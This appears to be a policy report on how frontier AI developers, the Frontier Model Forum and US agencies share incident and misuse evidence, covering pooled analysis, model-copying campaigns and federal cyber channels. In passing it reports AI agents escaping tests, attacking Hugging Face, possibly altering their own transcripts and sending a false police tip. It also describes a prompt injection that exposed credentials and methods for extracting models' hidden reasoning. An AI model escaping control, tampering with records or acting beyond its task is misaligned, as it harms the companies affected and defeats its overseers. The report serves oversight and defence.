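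Google has a further source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations as well as activity in Google's own Gemini models. An investigator at a victim's site may find traces of whichever model the attacker used, and Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists another report in the series that covers misuse of "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Google can therefore sometimes see a rival's model in use without the rival's help. Because Google's list of actors draws partly on these investigations, it is a different kind of sample from a list of banned accounts, which makes a simple overlap calculation even less reliable.

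### One cause that looks like several accidents

In another invented example, three companies each have an agent escape from a test in the same year. Each company would expect such an accident about once in 20 years, so each puts it down to bad luck, corrects a setting and carries on. If the accidents were unrelated, the chance of all three happening in a given year would be 1 in 8,000. Anyone who knew about all three would look for something the companies had in common, such as a piece of software or a test contractor, as Irregular was in this year's incidents.

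A shared supplier is worth investigating but doesn't establish the cause of the incidents, because frontier developers buy from so few specialist firms that almost any three of them will have one in common. Before blaming the supplier, an analyst would want to know how many of its other clients ran similar tests without trouble, and that information is also spread across companies.

Theft of access keys can produce the same pattern. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment, which caused it to reveal the credentials it held, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. Each provider would have seen strange activity on one customer's account, apparently by the customer itself. To recognise a single break-in, someone would have to notice that the same customer had lost control of its keys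 at several providers at once. The criminal went on to attack about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in roughly four days.

### Different definitions and selective disclosure

Two hypothetical companies each have a year in which 4 agents break out of their tests and 16 others try and fail. The first company counts every attempt and reports 20 incidents. The second counts only successes and reports 4, so the first looks five times worse. If both companies instead publish only the cases that an outsider had already noticed, which are 3 of the 4 break-outs at each company, a reader would conclude that outsiders notice every break-out, when they actually miss a quarter of them.

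The real reports differ even in what they count. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's analysis of malicious cyber activity counts accounts, 832 of them according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which would add 29 to a total of accounts but only 1 to a total of networks.

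A common vocabulary does not fully solve this. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into a standard list of attack techniques, and all of them fitted, but the list had no codes for the behaviours that set the most dangerous actors apart. If several companies used the list correctly and pooled their results, the combined data would still leave out those behaviours.

Selection also affects what readers can infer. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are its "most notable and novel" rather than typical ones. That choice is sensible for a warning to other companies, but readers can't use the cases to calculate how common any kind of misuse is. Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled actors may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other providers, in which case Anthropic's records would over-represent less careful actors.

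OpenAI and Anthropic do share a measure for influence operations, the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation's content spreads. Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One, and OpenAI put a Chinese-origin campaign in the same category in June 2026, so a reader knows that neither spread beyond a single platform. The scale works partly because social media posts are public and anyone can check how far they spread, whereas a control incident inside a developer's own test leaves no such public record.

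### An analyst with a stake in the finding

In a hypothetical case, a company reviews ten test failures with unclear causes. In five of them a safeguard failed, and in the other five the test was faulty. The reviewer helped build the safeguard and gives it the benefit of the doubt in two of the five cases where it failed, so the company reports three safeguard failures. If four companies do the same, their pooled total is 12 instead of 20. Collecting more reports would reduce the effect of random mistakes, which partly cancel out, but it would not correct this bias, because every reviewer errs in the same direction. A competitor's analyst has the opposite incentive and could also be wrong, but their involvement would force the first reviewer to explain the two doubtful decisions.

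OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote posts blaming AI data centers for higher household electricity bills. OpenAI connected the other to accounts on X that claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data, a claim it called "entirely false". OpenAI had an interest in the incidents it was reviewing. It builds data centers and needs its customers' trust, so it benefits if readers associate either complaint with Chinese propaganda.

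OpenAI showed some restraint in its analysis. It acknowledged that concern about energy prices is legitimate and found that the posts had reached almost nobody. It also noted that some images matched those of an earlier operation, but considered this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". X appears to have independently suspended the accounts that made the data claims, which supports the view that the accounts were fake. This does not settle whether any user data had leaked, which an outsider could not determine without access to OpenAI's systems.

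### The case against pooling

Pooling can create errors of its own. The best known is circular reporting, in which a claim returns to its source and looks like confirmation. In an invented example, company A warns a pool that a certain network address might belong to an attacker. Company B blocks the address because of the warning and records that it has flagged it. Company C sees two flags and issues an alert, and A reads the alert and becomes more confident. If the odds against the address being malicious were 20 to 1 at the start, and A's observation multiplies the odds that it is malicious by four, the probability is about 17%. Someone who treats the three companies' reports as independent observations of equal strength would multiply the odds by four three times and arrive at 76%.

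Propagandists deliberately make one source look like several. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova using Claude to write stories that several outlets then repeated, so that they seemed independently confirmed. In the same group of operations, an actor told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified. Caveats can also disappear by accident when members of a pool share reports in good faith, as each member shortens the previous member's report.

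The intelligence failure over Iraq shows how serious the effects of relying on a common source can be. According to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission interviewed hundreds of experts and reviewed thousands of documents to examine why American agencies had believed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission* (2005) quotes its conclusion that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’*, an opinion article hostile to the administration, identifies one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, as the main source of the claim that Iraq had a working biological weapons programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell also relied on Curveball's account when he told the United Nations about mobile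 laboratories, which gave the claim more authority without adding a second witness.

Errors in almost every judgement also suggest a shared assumption or pressure, since unrelated mistakes would not usually all point the same way. The WMD Commission blamed analysts' excessive attachment to their assumptions. It also reported that the analysts agreed that political pressure had never led them to alter a judgement. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that readers still could not tell whether the White House had caused the problem by pushing too hard, and so could not judge the commission's recommendation to push the agencies harder. The same page links to a news report that CIA analysts who were concerned about a faulty source had been "forced to leave". A pool of AI developers would risk settling early on one explanation, for example that agents escape because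 their tasks are impossible, and then interpreting each new incident to fit it.

The last drawback is the loss of an independent second review. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of real attacks. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 4% of attacks. If the second simply accepts the first's verdict, they will both miss 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. The disagreement between OpenAI and its outside reviewers about the July attack might never have surfaced if they had written a joint report.

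None of this is a strong argument for keeping evidence apart. Circular reporting happens when organisations exchange conclusions without showing where they came from. An agency that knew its reports all led back to Curveball would have had good reason to discount them. OpenAI handled a similar situation well in October 2025, when it noticed that some Korean-language accounts matched activity described by the security company Trellix and consistent with North Korean hackers. OpenAI reported the match but said it could not independently make that attribution, so readers know not to treat its report as a second source for it.

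### Shared evidence with separate judgements

Sharing the evidence but writing the judgements separately keeps the benefits of both approaches. Each company adds its records to the pool and labels each item with a code identifying the original observation. The code stays with the item when someone copies or summarises it, so three flags based on one observation count as one. Analysts match the records across companies before they remove names. Each analyst then writes down a conclusion, a level of confidence and the supporting items, and submits this before reading anyone else's. The analysts meet only after they have all submitted. They may change their minds, but the first versions stay on file and the final report includes any remaining disagreement.

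All three analysts would see the full 7 points for the actor who scored 2, 2 and 3. Two might conclude that an attack is under way, while the third might recognise the customer as a licensed security tester whose work explains most of the points. If a joint discussion starts with the two confident analysts, the third might say nothing, but if each analyst writes down a judgement, everyone can read the explanation. The analyst whose own company's safeguard is in question can still contribute, because colleagues without that stake have judged the same records.

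This takes time, which is a drawback during an attack. The pool can send an urgent warning first, provided that it states how many independent observations support the warning, and leave the written judgements for later. Separate writing also does not protect against a false record, because every analyst would start from the same falsehood. Where agents may have altered their own transcripts, at least one analyst should start with evidence that the agents' operator did not produce, such as the logs of the company the agents attacked.

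## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and its use against model copying

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel where competing frontier developers exchange some of their evidence. In March 2025, its six members agreed on what information they may share through the channel and how recipients may use it. About a year later, three of them reportedly began using the channel against companies that copy their models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers. This is the clearest known case of rivals comparing evidence about the same actors, but they have published very little about the results.

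### What members may share and how they may use it

The Frontier Model Forum set out to build an information-sharing channel when it launched in July 2023, and it reached an agreement 20 months later. It spent the last year of that time working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

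The agreement sorts the material into three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws, such as jailbreaks, that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The definition of a threat concerns attacks on a model rather than harmful uses of it. The criminals in the hospital example did not break into either model or get past its safeguards, so on a narrow reading their activity is not a threat under the agreement. The members may read the definition more broadly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* lists timestamps and technical details of "suspected misuse" among the possible contents of shared records.

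The Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine permitted uses in May 2026. A recipient may use what it learns only for these purposes:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attackers, for example by building profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Guide safety training, including with artificial examples that address a known gap |
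| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests and staged attacks that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Develop internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
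| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

A member may therefore train its model on a rival's material, but only if the training addresses a safety gap. This limit would be hard to enforce. Prompts and outputs that show how someone misused a rival's model in chemistry also show how well that model answers chemistry questions. A recipient that used them to make its own model better at chemistry would be breaking the rules, but the company that supplied the data would struggle to prove it.

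The nine uses do not include warning a possible victim. If the second company in the hospital example learned through the Forum that its customer was preparing an attack, it could close the account and look for similar ones. Whether it could also warn the hospital would depend on the confidentiality terms, which the Forum has not published.

### How the exchange stays confidential

Members send material to the Forum, which passes it on to other members. The privacy notice describes most of this material as technical, such as vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or answers). Some of it includes personal data, such as online identifiers and the text of a user's prompts. Recipients must keep this data confidential and use it only for AI safety and security. The Forum keeps personal data for as long as it considers necessary, without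 a fixed limit, and will hand it over if it receives a valid legal demand.

The Frontier Model Forum also has what it calls legal and technical architecture to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not explained how this works, including whether a lawyer checks each item before a rival sees it or whether the recipient learns which company sent it.

Of the three designs described earlier, the Forum is closest to a clearing house, though members can use it to share prompts and outputs as well as network addresses. It describes its role as bringing together its members' technical teams, and does not mention having its own analysts to match records across companies.

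The text of the agreement is also private, as are the number of items shared and any penalty for misusing them. In a voluntary scheme, a member could receive everything the others share without contributing anything. The other five might notice if they can see who sends what, but nobody outside the Forum could.

### A jailbreak from discovery to a rival's fix

Suppose a researcher at one member company finds a prompt that makes the company's model give dangerous advice about a pathogen. The prompt is a vulnerability under the agreement, so the company may send it to the Forum. A rival that receives the prompt can try it on its own models, which counts as an evaluation. If the prompt works, the rival can generate variations on it, train its model to refuse them all and add them to its filters. It can also search its logs for customers who have already used the prompt.

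The sources confirm only parts of this sequence. Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum tested briefings based on members' publications, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found, and notified researchers working on the same problems at other companies. By February 2026 members had shared whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also claims that shared information has made members' models safer, but it has not identified any jailbreak that one member found and another fixed. The early briefings are weak evidence for the value of a private channel, because they concerned work that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing anyway.

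The main benefit of sharing a jailbreak is that companies can fix it sooner. In an invented example, six companies search independently for the same jailbreak. Each takes 60 days on average, with the same chance of success each day. The first company finds it after about 10 days on average, and the last after about 147. If every company works alone and needs 5 days for a fix, at least one model stays unprotected for about 152 days. If the first company tells the others at once, all six are protected after about 15 days. The benefit is smaller if the companies search in similar ways, because they would then find the jailbreak at about the same time anyway. There is no benefit if the jailbreak works on only one company's model.

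### The Forum's account of its results

The Frontier Model Forum reported on its progress three times in the first half of 2026. In February, it said that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds covered by the agreement. It also said they had used the channel to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either an honest or a harmful purpose in biology or computer security. In May, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and claimed concrete safety and security improvements across its member companies. On June 4, its executive director testified before a House subcommittee that the Forum had "successfully established" its sharing mechanism and that all its members were party to the agreement (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

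All of these claims come from the Forum itself, and none includes a count. The Forum has good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but that reason does not apply to the number of items shared, the number of members that contributed or the usual time between a warning and a fix. The time to a fix would be the most useful, since one company could inflate the number of items by sending thousands of variations on a single prompt. The claims may well be true, but outsiders currently cannot tell whether members share information often or only occasionally. The May document also describes sharing among the members as something they have "piloted", which suggests a more tentative effort than the February update does.

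### Who and what remain outside

The February update announced a plan to try out sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum was still working on this, and there is no public sign that any non-member has joined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no such announcement. The last new members it shows are Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, so members cannot match their records with xAI's through the Forum. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood named xAI among the American developers that have accused Chinese companies of copying their models.

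Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a separate standards body. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body could make incident sharing a condition of membership, but it could also do its work without collecting incident data.

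The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not clearly cover control incidents. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's page on the agreement's scope, mentions "model autonomy" only as a capability of concern. A member could therefore tell the others that its new model can work unsupervised for a long time, but not necessarily that the model escaped from a test. The escape might qualify as a weakness that compromises the model's safety, since the definition is broad, but all the examples given for that category involve people attacking a model. The Forum has also told NIST that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

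Nothing public suggests that members used the channel to warn one another about their agents in 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, says that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and statements by the developers and the companies their agents had breached. A confidential exchange would not appear in these sources, so members may still have shared information privately. But Anthropic began reviewing its tests only after OpenAI's public announcement, which would be odd if OpenAI had already warned it privately.

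### Three companies report copying

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". It is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Adversarial distillation is the use of this technique on another company's model without permission. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the cost, but may not acquire its safeguards.

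The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) describes how developers' models are copied. The most valuable material for copiers is the original model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its final answer, which developers usually hide from users. Copiers can ask for the reasoning behind a difficult mathematics problem, or submit a draft of such reasoning for the model to correct. They can also ask the model to grade another model's answers and explain the marks. Students, teachers and researchers make all these requests for honest reasons, so a single request gives a developer almost no evidence of copying.

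On February 12, 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The prompts told Gemini to think in the same language as the user's question. Google concluded from the range of questions that the copier wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world but named none of them.

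In a memo to the House select committee on China on the same day, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. The memo described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had connected the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News. In Just Security's summary, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting round access restrictions and systematically harvesting the models' outputs. The passages quoted in these accounts describe DeepSeek's methods but not how much it took.

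Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which OpenAI had singled out, therefore accounted for only about 1% of the total, but even a small number of exchanges can be useful. In some of them, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces the scores needed for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers).

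The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts behaved alike. They sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Some of the accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic then used technical details of the requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched such details in Moonshot's case to the public profiles of senior staff.

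Like the companies' incident counts, these figures are not comparable, because Google counted prompts in one campaign and Anthropic counted exchanges in three. Anthropic also had a political interest in its result, since it cited the campaigns to support American restrictions on chip exports to China. Outsiders cannot check its evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot, because Anthropic published a description of that evidence and not the records. The evidence as described seems strong because it links the campaigns to identifiable people.

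### What the companies gain by matching records

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the news as a public announcement by the companies and adds that they would publicly report what they found. Because Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, it is less certain what the companies had committed to.

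In February, Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic identify who was behind a campaign. Anthropic does not name the partners or mention the Forum. The April arrangement may have turned these occasional contacts into a regular exchange.

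The copiers' methods leave many records that the companies can compare. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers buy it from proxy services, which resell access to several developers' models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the proxy service opens another. If a second developer learns which addresses and payment methods the network uses, it can search its own records for the whole network instead of waiting to notice each account separately.

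A match between two developers' flags can also make a suspicion much more reliable. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million customers are copiers, and its detector flags 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of the flagged customers are copiers. Suppose all the customers also use a second developer with an equally good detector. If the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, both will flag about 900 copiers and 100 honest customers, so about 90% of the customers flagged by both will be copiers.

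In practice the developers' mistakes would be related. A researcher who compares several companies' models by having each grade thousands of essays looks like a copier to every company, for the same reason. If the second developer also flags one in ten of the honest customers flagged by the first, the joint list contains about 1,000 honest customers, and slightly less than half the customers on it are copiers. If developers banned everyone on the list, many honest customers might lose access to several services at once. The companies therefore need a human review before a ban, or at least a way for customers to appeal.

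Developers could also compare prompts, since a company that wants to train on the outputs of several other developers' models has reason to ask them all the same questions. They could look for such overlaps without showing one another any text by exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed so that identical texts give identical codes. But changing a single comma changes the hash completely, and Anthropic saw copiers using variations of a prompt. To catch these, developers would need to share the common template or some measure of similarity, which reveals more of what customers wrote. They would also have to exclude public test questions, which honest researchers send to every new model. The companies have not explained which methods they use.

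Shared records would also help a developer judge whether its defences work. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier this quick could also move to a competitor's new release. Anthropic would then see the copier's traffic fall and might credit its latest safeguards. If the competitor's traffic rose on the same day, the two companies could tell that the copier had moved rather than stopped.

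The exchange may still be missing some relevant records. The proxy networks spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, and a cloud company may know more than the model's developer about who pays for an account. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run large cloud services, belong to the Forum, but Bloomberg names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as participants in the exchange.

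The companies have released no figures on what the exchange has achieved. The Forum's May document, published five weeks after Bloomberg's report, does not mention distillation. In June, Meserole called for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. This suggests legal doubts were still limiting the exchange two months after it began.

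### Why the companies cooperated against copiers

Copying threatens all three companies' revenue. The FDD brief notes that many leading Chinese models, allegedly trained on Western ones, are cheaper or free. A developer that kept a proxy network's addresses to itself would gain little from its rivals' losses, because a copier can use what it learns from a rival's model to compete with everyone. The developer also gives away very little by sharing the addresses, since they describe someone else's conduct.

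The companies also give a safety reason. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using it for bioweapons or cyberattacks, and that the danger grows if the copier lets anyone download it. This concern is serious, and it matters for the agreement because members may use shared information only for safety and security. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, however, describes distillation as a form of intellectual property theft that does not usually endanger ordinary users and is mainly a risk to developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Google's makes it easier to see why competitors acted together. Although members had been free to share jailbreaks for a year, the first joint effort to attract wide attention protected their products.

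The incentives are different when a company's own agent breaks out of a test. To share the incident, the company has to admit that its safeguards failed. Its rivals learn from the failure and may mention it to the company's customers, while the company gets nothing in return unless they have failures of their own to report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. That fear is reasonable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

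Companies have been slow to publish incidents of this kind. The security company Manifold examined 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent did something harmful that its operator had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells protection against such agents, and its count leaves out incidents that companies never published. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar delay. On July 18 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic disclosed it 83 days later, on October 9.

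These are delays in publication, so they do not show how quickly companies might warn one another in private. They also include the time a company needs to discover an incident and work out what happened. Still, other developers can lose a great deal while they wait. By late September, four of the Forum's six members had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests. The problem was about as common among them as copying was, but each company disclosed its incidents separately.

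The Forum reports that its members share jailbreaks, even though a jailbreak that works on a company's model exposes an embarrassing weakness in it. Sharing them is fairly safe because every developer has the same problem and because a jailbreak found by a company's own researchers has usually hurt nobody. For the same reasons, a developer could tell its rivals about an agent that got past one barrier in a test and stopped at the next. This would be much less risky than reporting that an agent had reached another company's servers, and it would warn rivals early enough for them to check their own tests.

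## The planned AI information-sharing center and the federal cyber channels

Banks, water utilities and hospitals in the United States each have a body through which they exchange warnings about cyberattacks. In July 2025 the White House ordered one for AI, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have opened. Other federal channels already accept reports about AI systems. Their designers built them for reports of cyberattacks, so the channels handle details such as an attacker's network address well but are poorly suited to accounts of what a company's own AI agent did.

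### How an ISAC works

The usual model is FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The industry founded it in 1999, after a presidential directive asked each critical sector to organise the sharing of threat information. It is a non-profit that admits only financial firms, which pay annual dues that rise with their size.

Suppose a bank notices that someone is emailing its staff a malicious attachment. Its security team submits the sender's address, the file's signature and a short description through a members' portal, with or without the bank's name. The team also gives the report a colour that limits how far recipients may share it, from red (only the people who receive it) to clear (anyone). FS-ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and send out an alert. Much of the material is machine-readable, so another bank's software can block the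 address before anyone there reads the alert.

Leaving a bank's name out of a report protects it because FS-ISAC has thousands of members and a malicious attachment could have reached any of them. Doing the same for a frontier developer would protect it much less, because there are only a handful of such companies and details like the test an agent was taking or the tools it had would often reveal whose agent it was.

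The C2 ISAC, which the telecommunications industry founded in May 2026, is a closer comparison in size. According to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026), its eight founders include AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, which compete for the same customers. The founders' chief security officers make up the first board, and a former official of CISA and the FBI runs the center day to day. The founders wanted to see threats that each company's own defences miss. The center is too young to have shown results, but its founding shows that a few large rivals can set up an ISAC without a government order.

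### The AI-ISAC since July 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create an AI-ISAC, working with the National Cyber Director's office at the White House and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its purpose, as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the plan, is to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" among the country's critical industries. It would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than an industry.

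Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, gave the fullest official statement since then at a trade association's meeting on February 3, 2026. He told reporters that a draft memo with several options was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups and were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen also worried that a badly designed center would drive companies to create "a separate, parallel group" later.

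These concerns are reasonable, given that the Frontier Model Forum already had its own channel. But because of the delay, developers had no such center when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months later. Nothing published since February indicates that the center has opened.

The government has shifted much of its attention to newer projects. On October 4 the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that CISA had no visible part in it, although its parent department is supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. CISA is still involved to some extent, as it co-signed the federal practices on control incidents 12 days after the announcement.

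The task force may address some of the same issues. It has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, and on November 12 its members discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They also discussed how to let infrastructure operators disclose attacks without fearing legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, stresses that the task force had only discussed these ideas and had adopted no rule or new legal protection.

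### Who would belong and what they would share

The published mandate does not specify who can join. A center limited to frontier developers would largely duplicate the Forum, with xAI added. That might help members trust one another with detailed accounts, but it would exclude others that hold useful evidence, such as the testing contractor Irregular, cloud providers and companies whose systems AI agents have entered.

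The plan's reference to critical infrastructure suggests a much wider membership, including the banks and hospitals that use AI. Wide membership suits short warnings, because a hospital can act on a warning that attackers are exploiting a particular AI product, and the developer loses little if thousands of people read it. But the developer would be unlikely to share a transcript of its agent's reasoning that widely. A center could have an open tier for warnings and a small group for full accounts, much as FS-ISAC's colours already limit who sees what.

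The mandate is narrower on subject matter. "AI-security threat information" clearly includes stolen access keys, poisoned training data and criminals who use models to break into networks. It is less clear whether it includes an agent that leaves its task with no attacker involved. Cybersecurity Dive expects the center to deal with phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, which all fit the older idea of a threat as something that involves an attacker. If the final memo keeps to that list, the AI-ISAC will cover few of the incidents that were widely reported in 2026.

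### The channels already open

CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership in which government and company specialists plan for and respond to cyberattacks. In January 2025 it issued a playbook for AI, after developing it with AI companies and testing it in two exercises. Under this voluntary playbook, a company that finds an attack or a weakness fills in a checklist with what happened, how its staff noticed, which AI system is affected and what technical traces the attacker left. The company marks how widely the information may be shared and sends it to CISA. CISA staff validate the report, compare it with other information and add what they know. If the case looks serious, they bring in other partners to analyse it together and agree on a response. CISA then warns those at risk.

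The serious cases would therefore get a form of joint analysis, but only from a group that CISA assembles for each event. Nobody in the arrangement is responsible for continually looking for patterns across all the companies' records.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, opened a second channel in October 2024. Its AI Incident Sharing initiative grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Any organisation can submit an incident on a website. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the incident with a group of trusted members. Organisations that submit incidents are considered for membership, which gives companies a reason to contribute. As far as outsiders can tell, the Forum's agreement has no such incentive.

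There is little public evidence that frontier developers use either channel. Neither CISA nor MITRE appears to publish how many AI incident reports it receives or how many warnings led to a fix. In May 2026 Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, still listed the JCDC among the agency's partnerships with industry, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*, so the channel had survived the change of administration. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations of the July attack by contacting each other directly.

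The most active new federal channel, Gold Eagle, handles a related problem, software flaws that AI models discover. The White House announced this clearinghouse on July 14, 2026, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Advanced models find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. According to a White House official quoted in Gold (2026), *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold Eagle removes duplicated effort, confirms that a flaw is real, and has engineers from industry and government decide which flaws to fix first. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that it passes confirmed flaws to software makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The White House would not name the companies taking part.

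Gold Eagle is meant for flaws like those OpenAI's agents exploited in the package server Artifactory, which other companies running the same software would want to know about quickly. It has no obvious place for the agents' habit of building message boards, since that isn't a flaw in anyone's software.

### What the 2015 Act protects

All these channels depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. Before it passed, a company that gave its network data to a competitor or to the government had to consider privacy law, antitrust law and the risk of a lawsuit. The Act lets companies share two kinds of material for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

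The first is a cyber threat indicator, which is information necessary to describe or identify a threat. The statute's examples include malicious reconnaissance of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control and the harm an incident caused. The second is a defensive measure, such as a rule that blocks a malicious file. Both definitions use the term "cybersecurity threat", which means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data.

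A company that shares such material according to the rules receives several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for the act of sharing.
- Rivals may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another investigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law. The exemption does not extend to prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.
- Giving material to the government does not waive legal privilege or the protection of trade secrets, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request.
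- Regulators may not use it for enforcement against the company.

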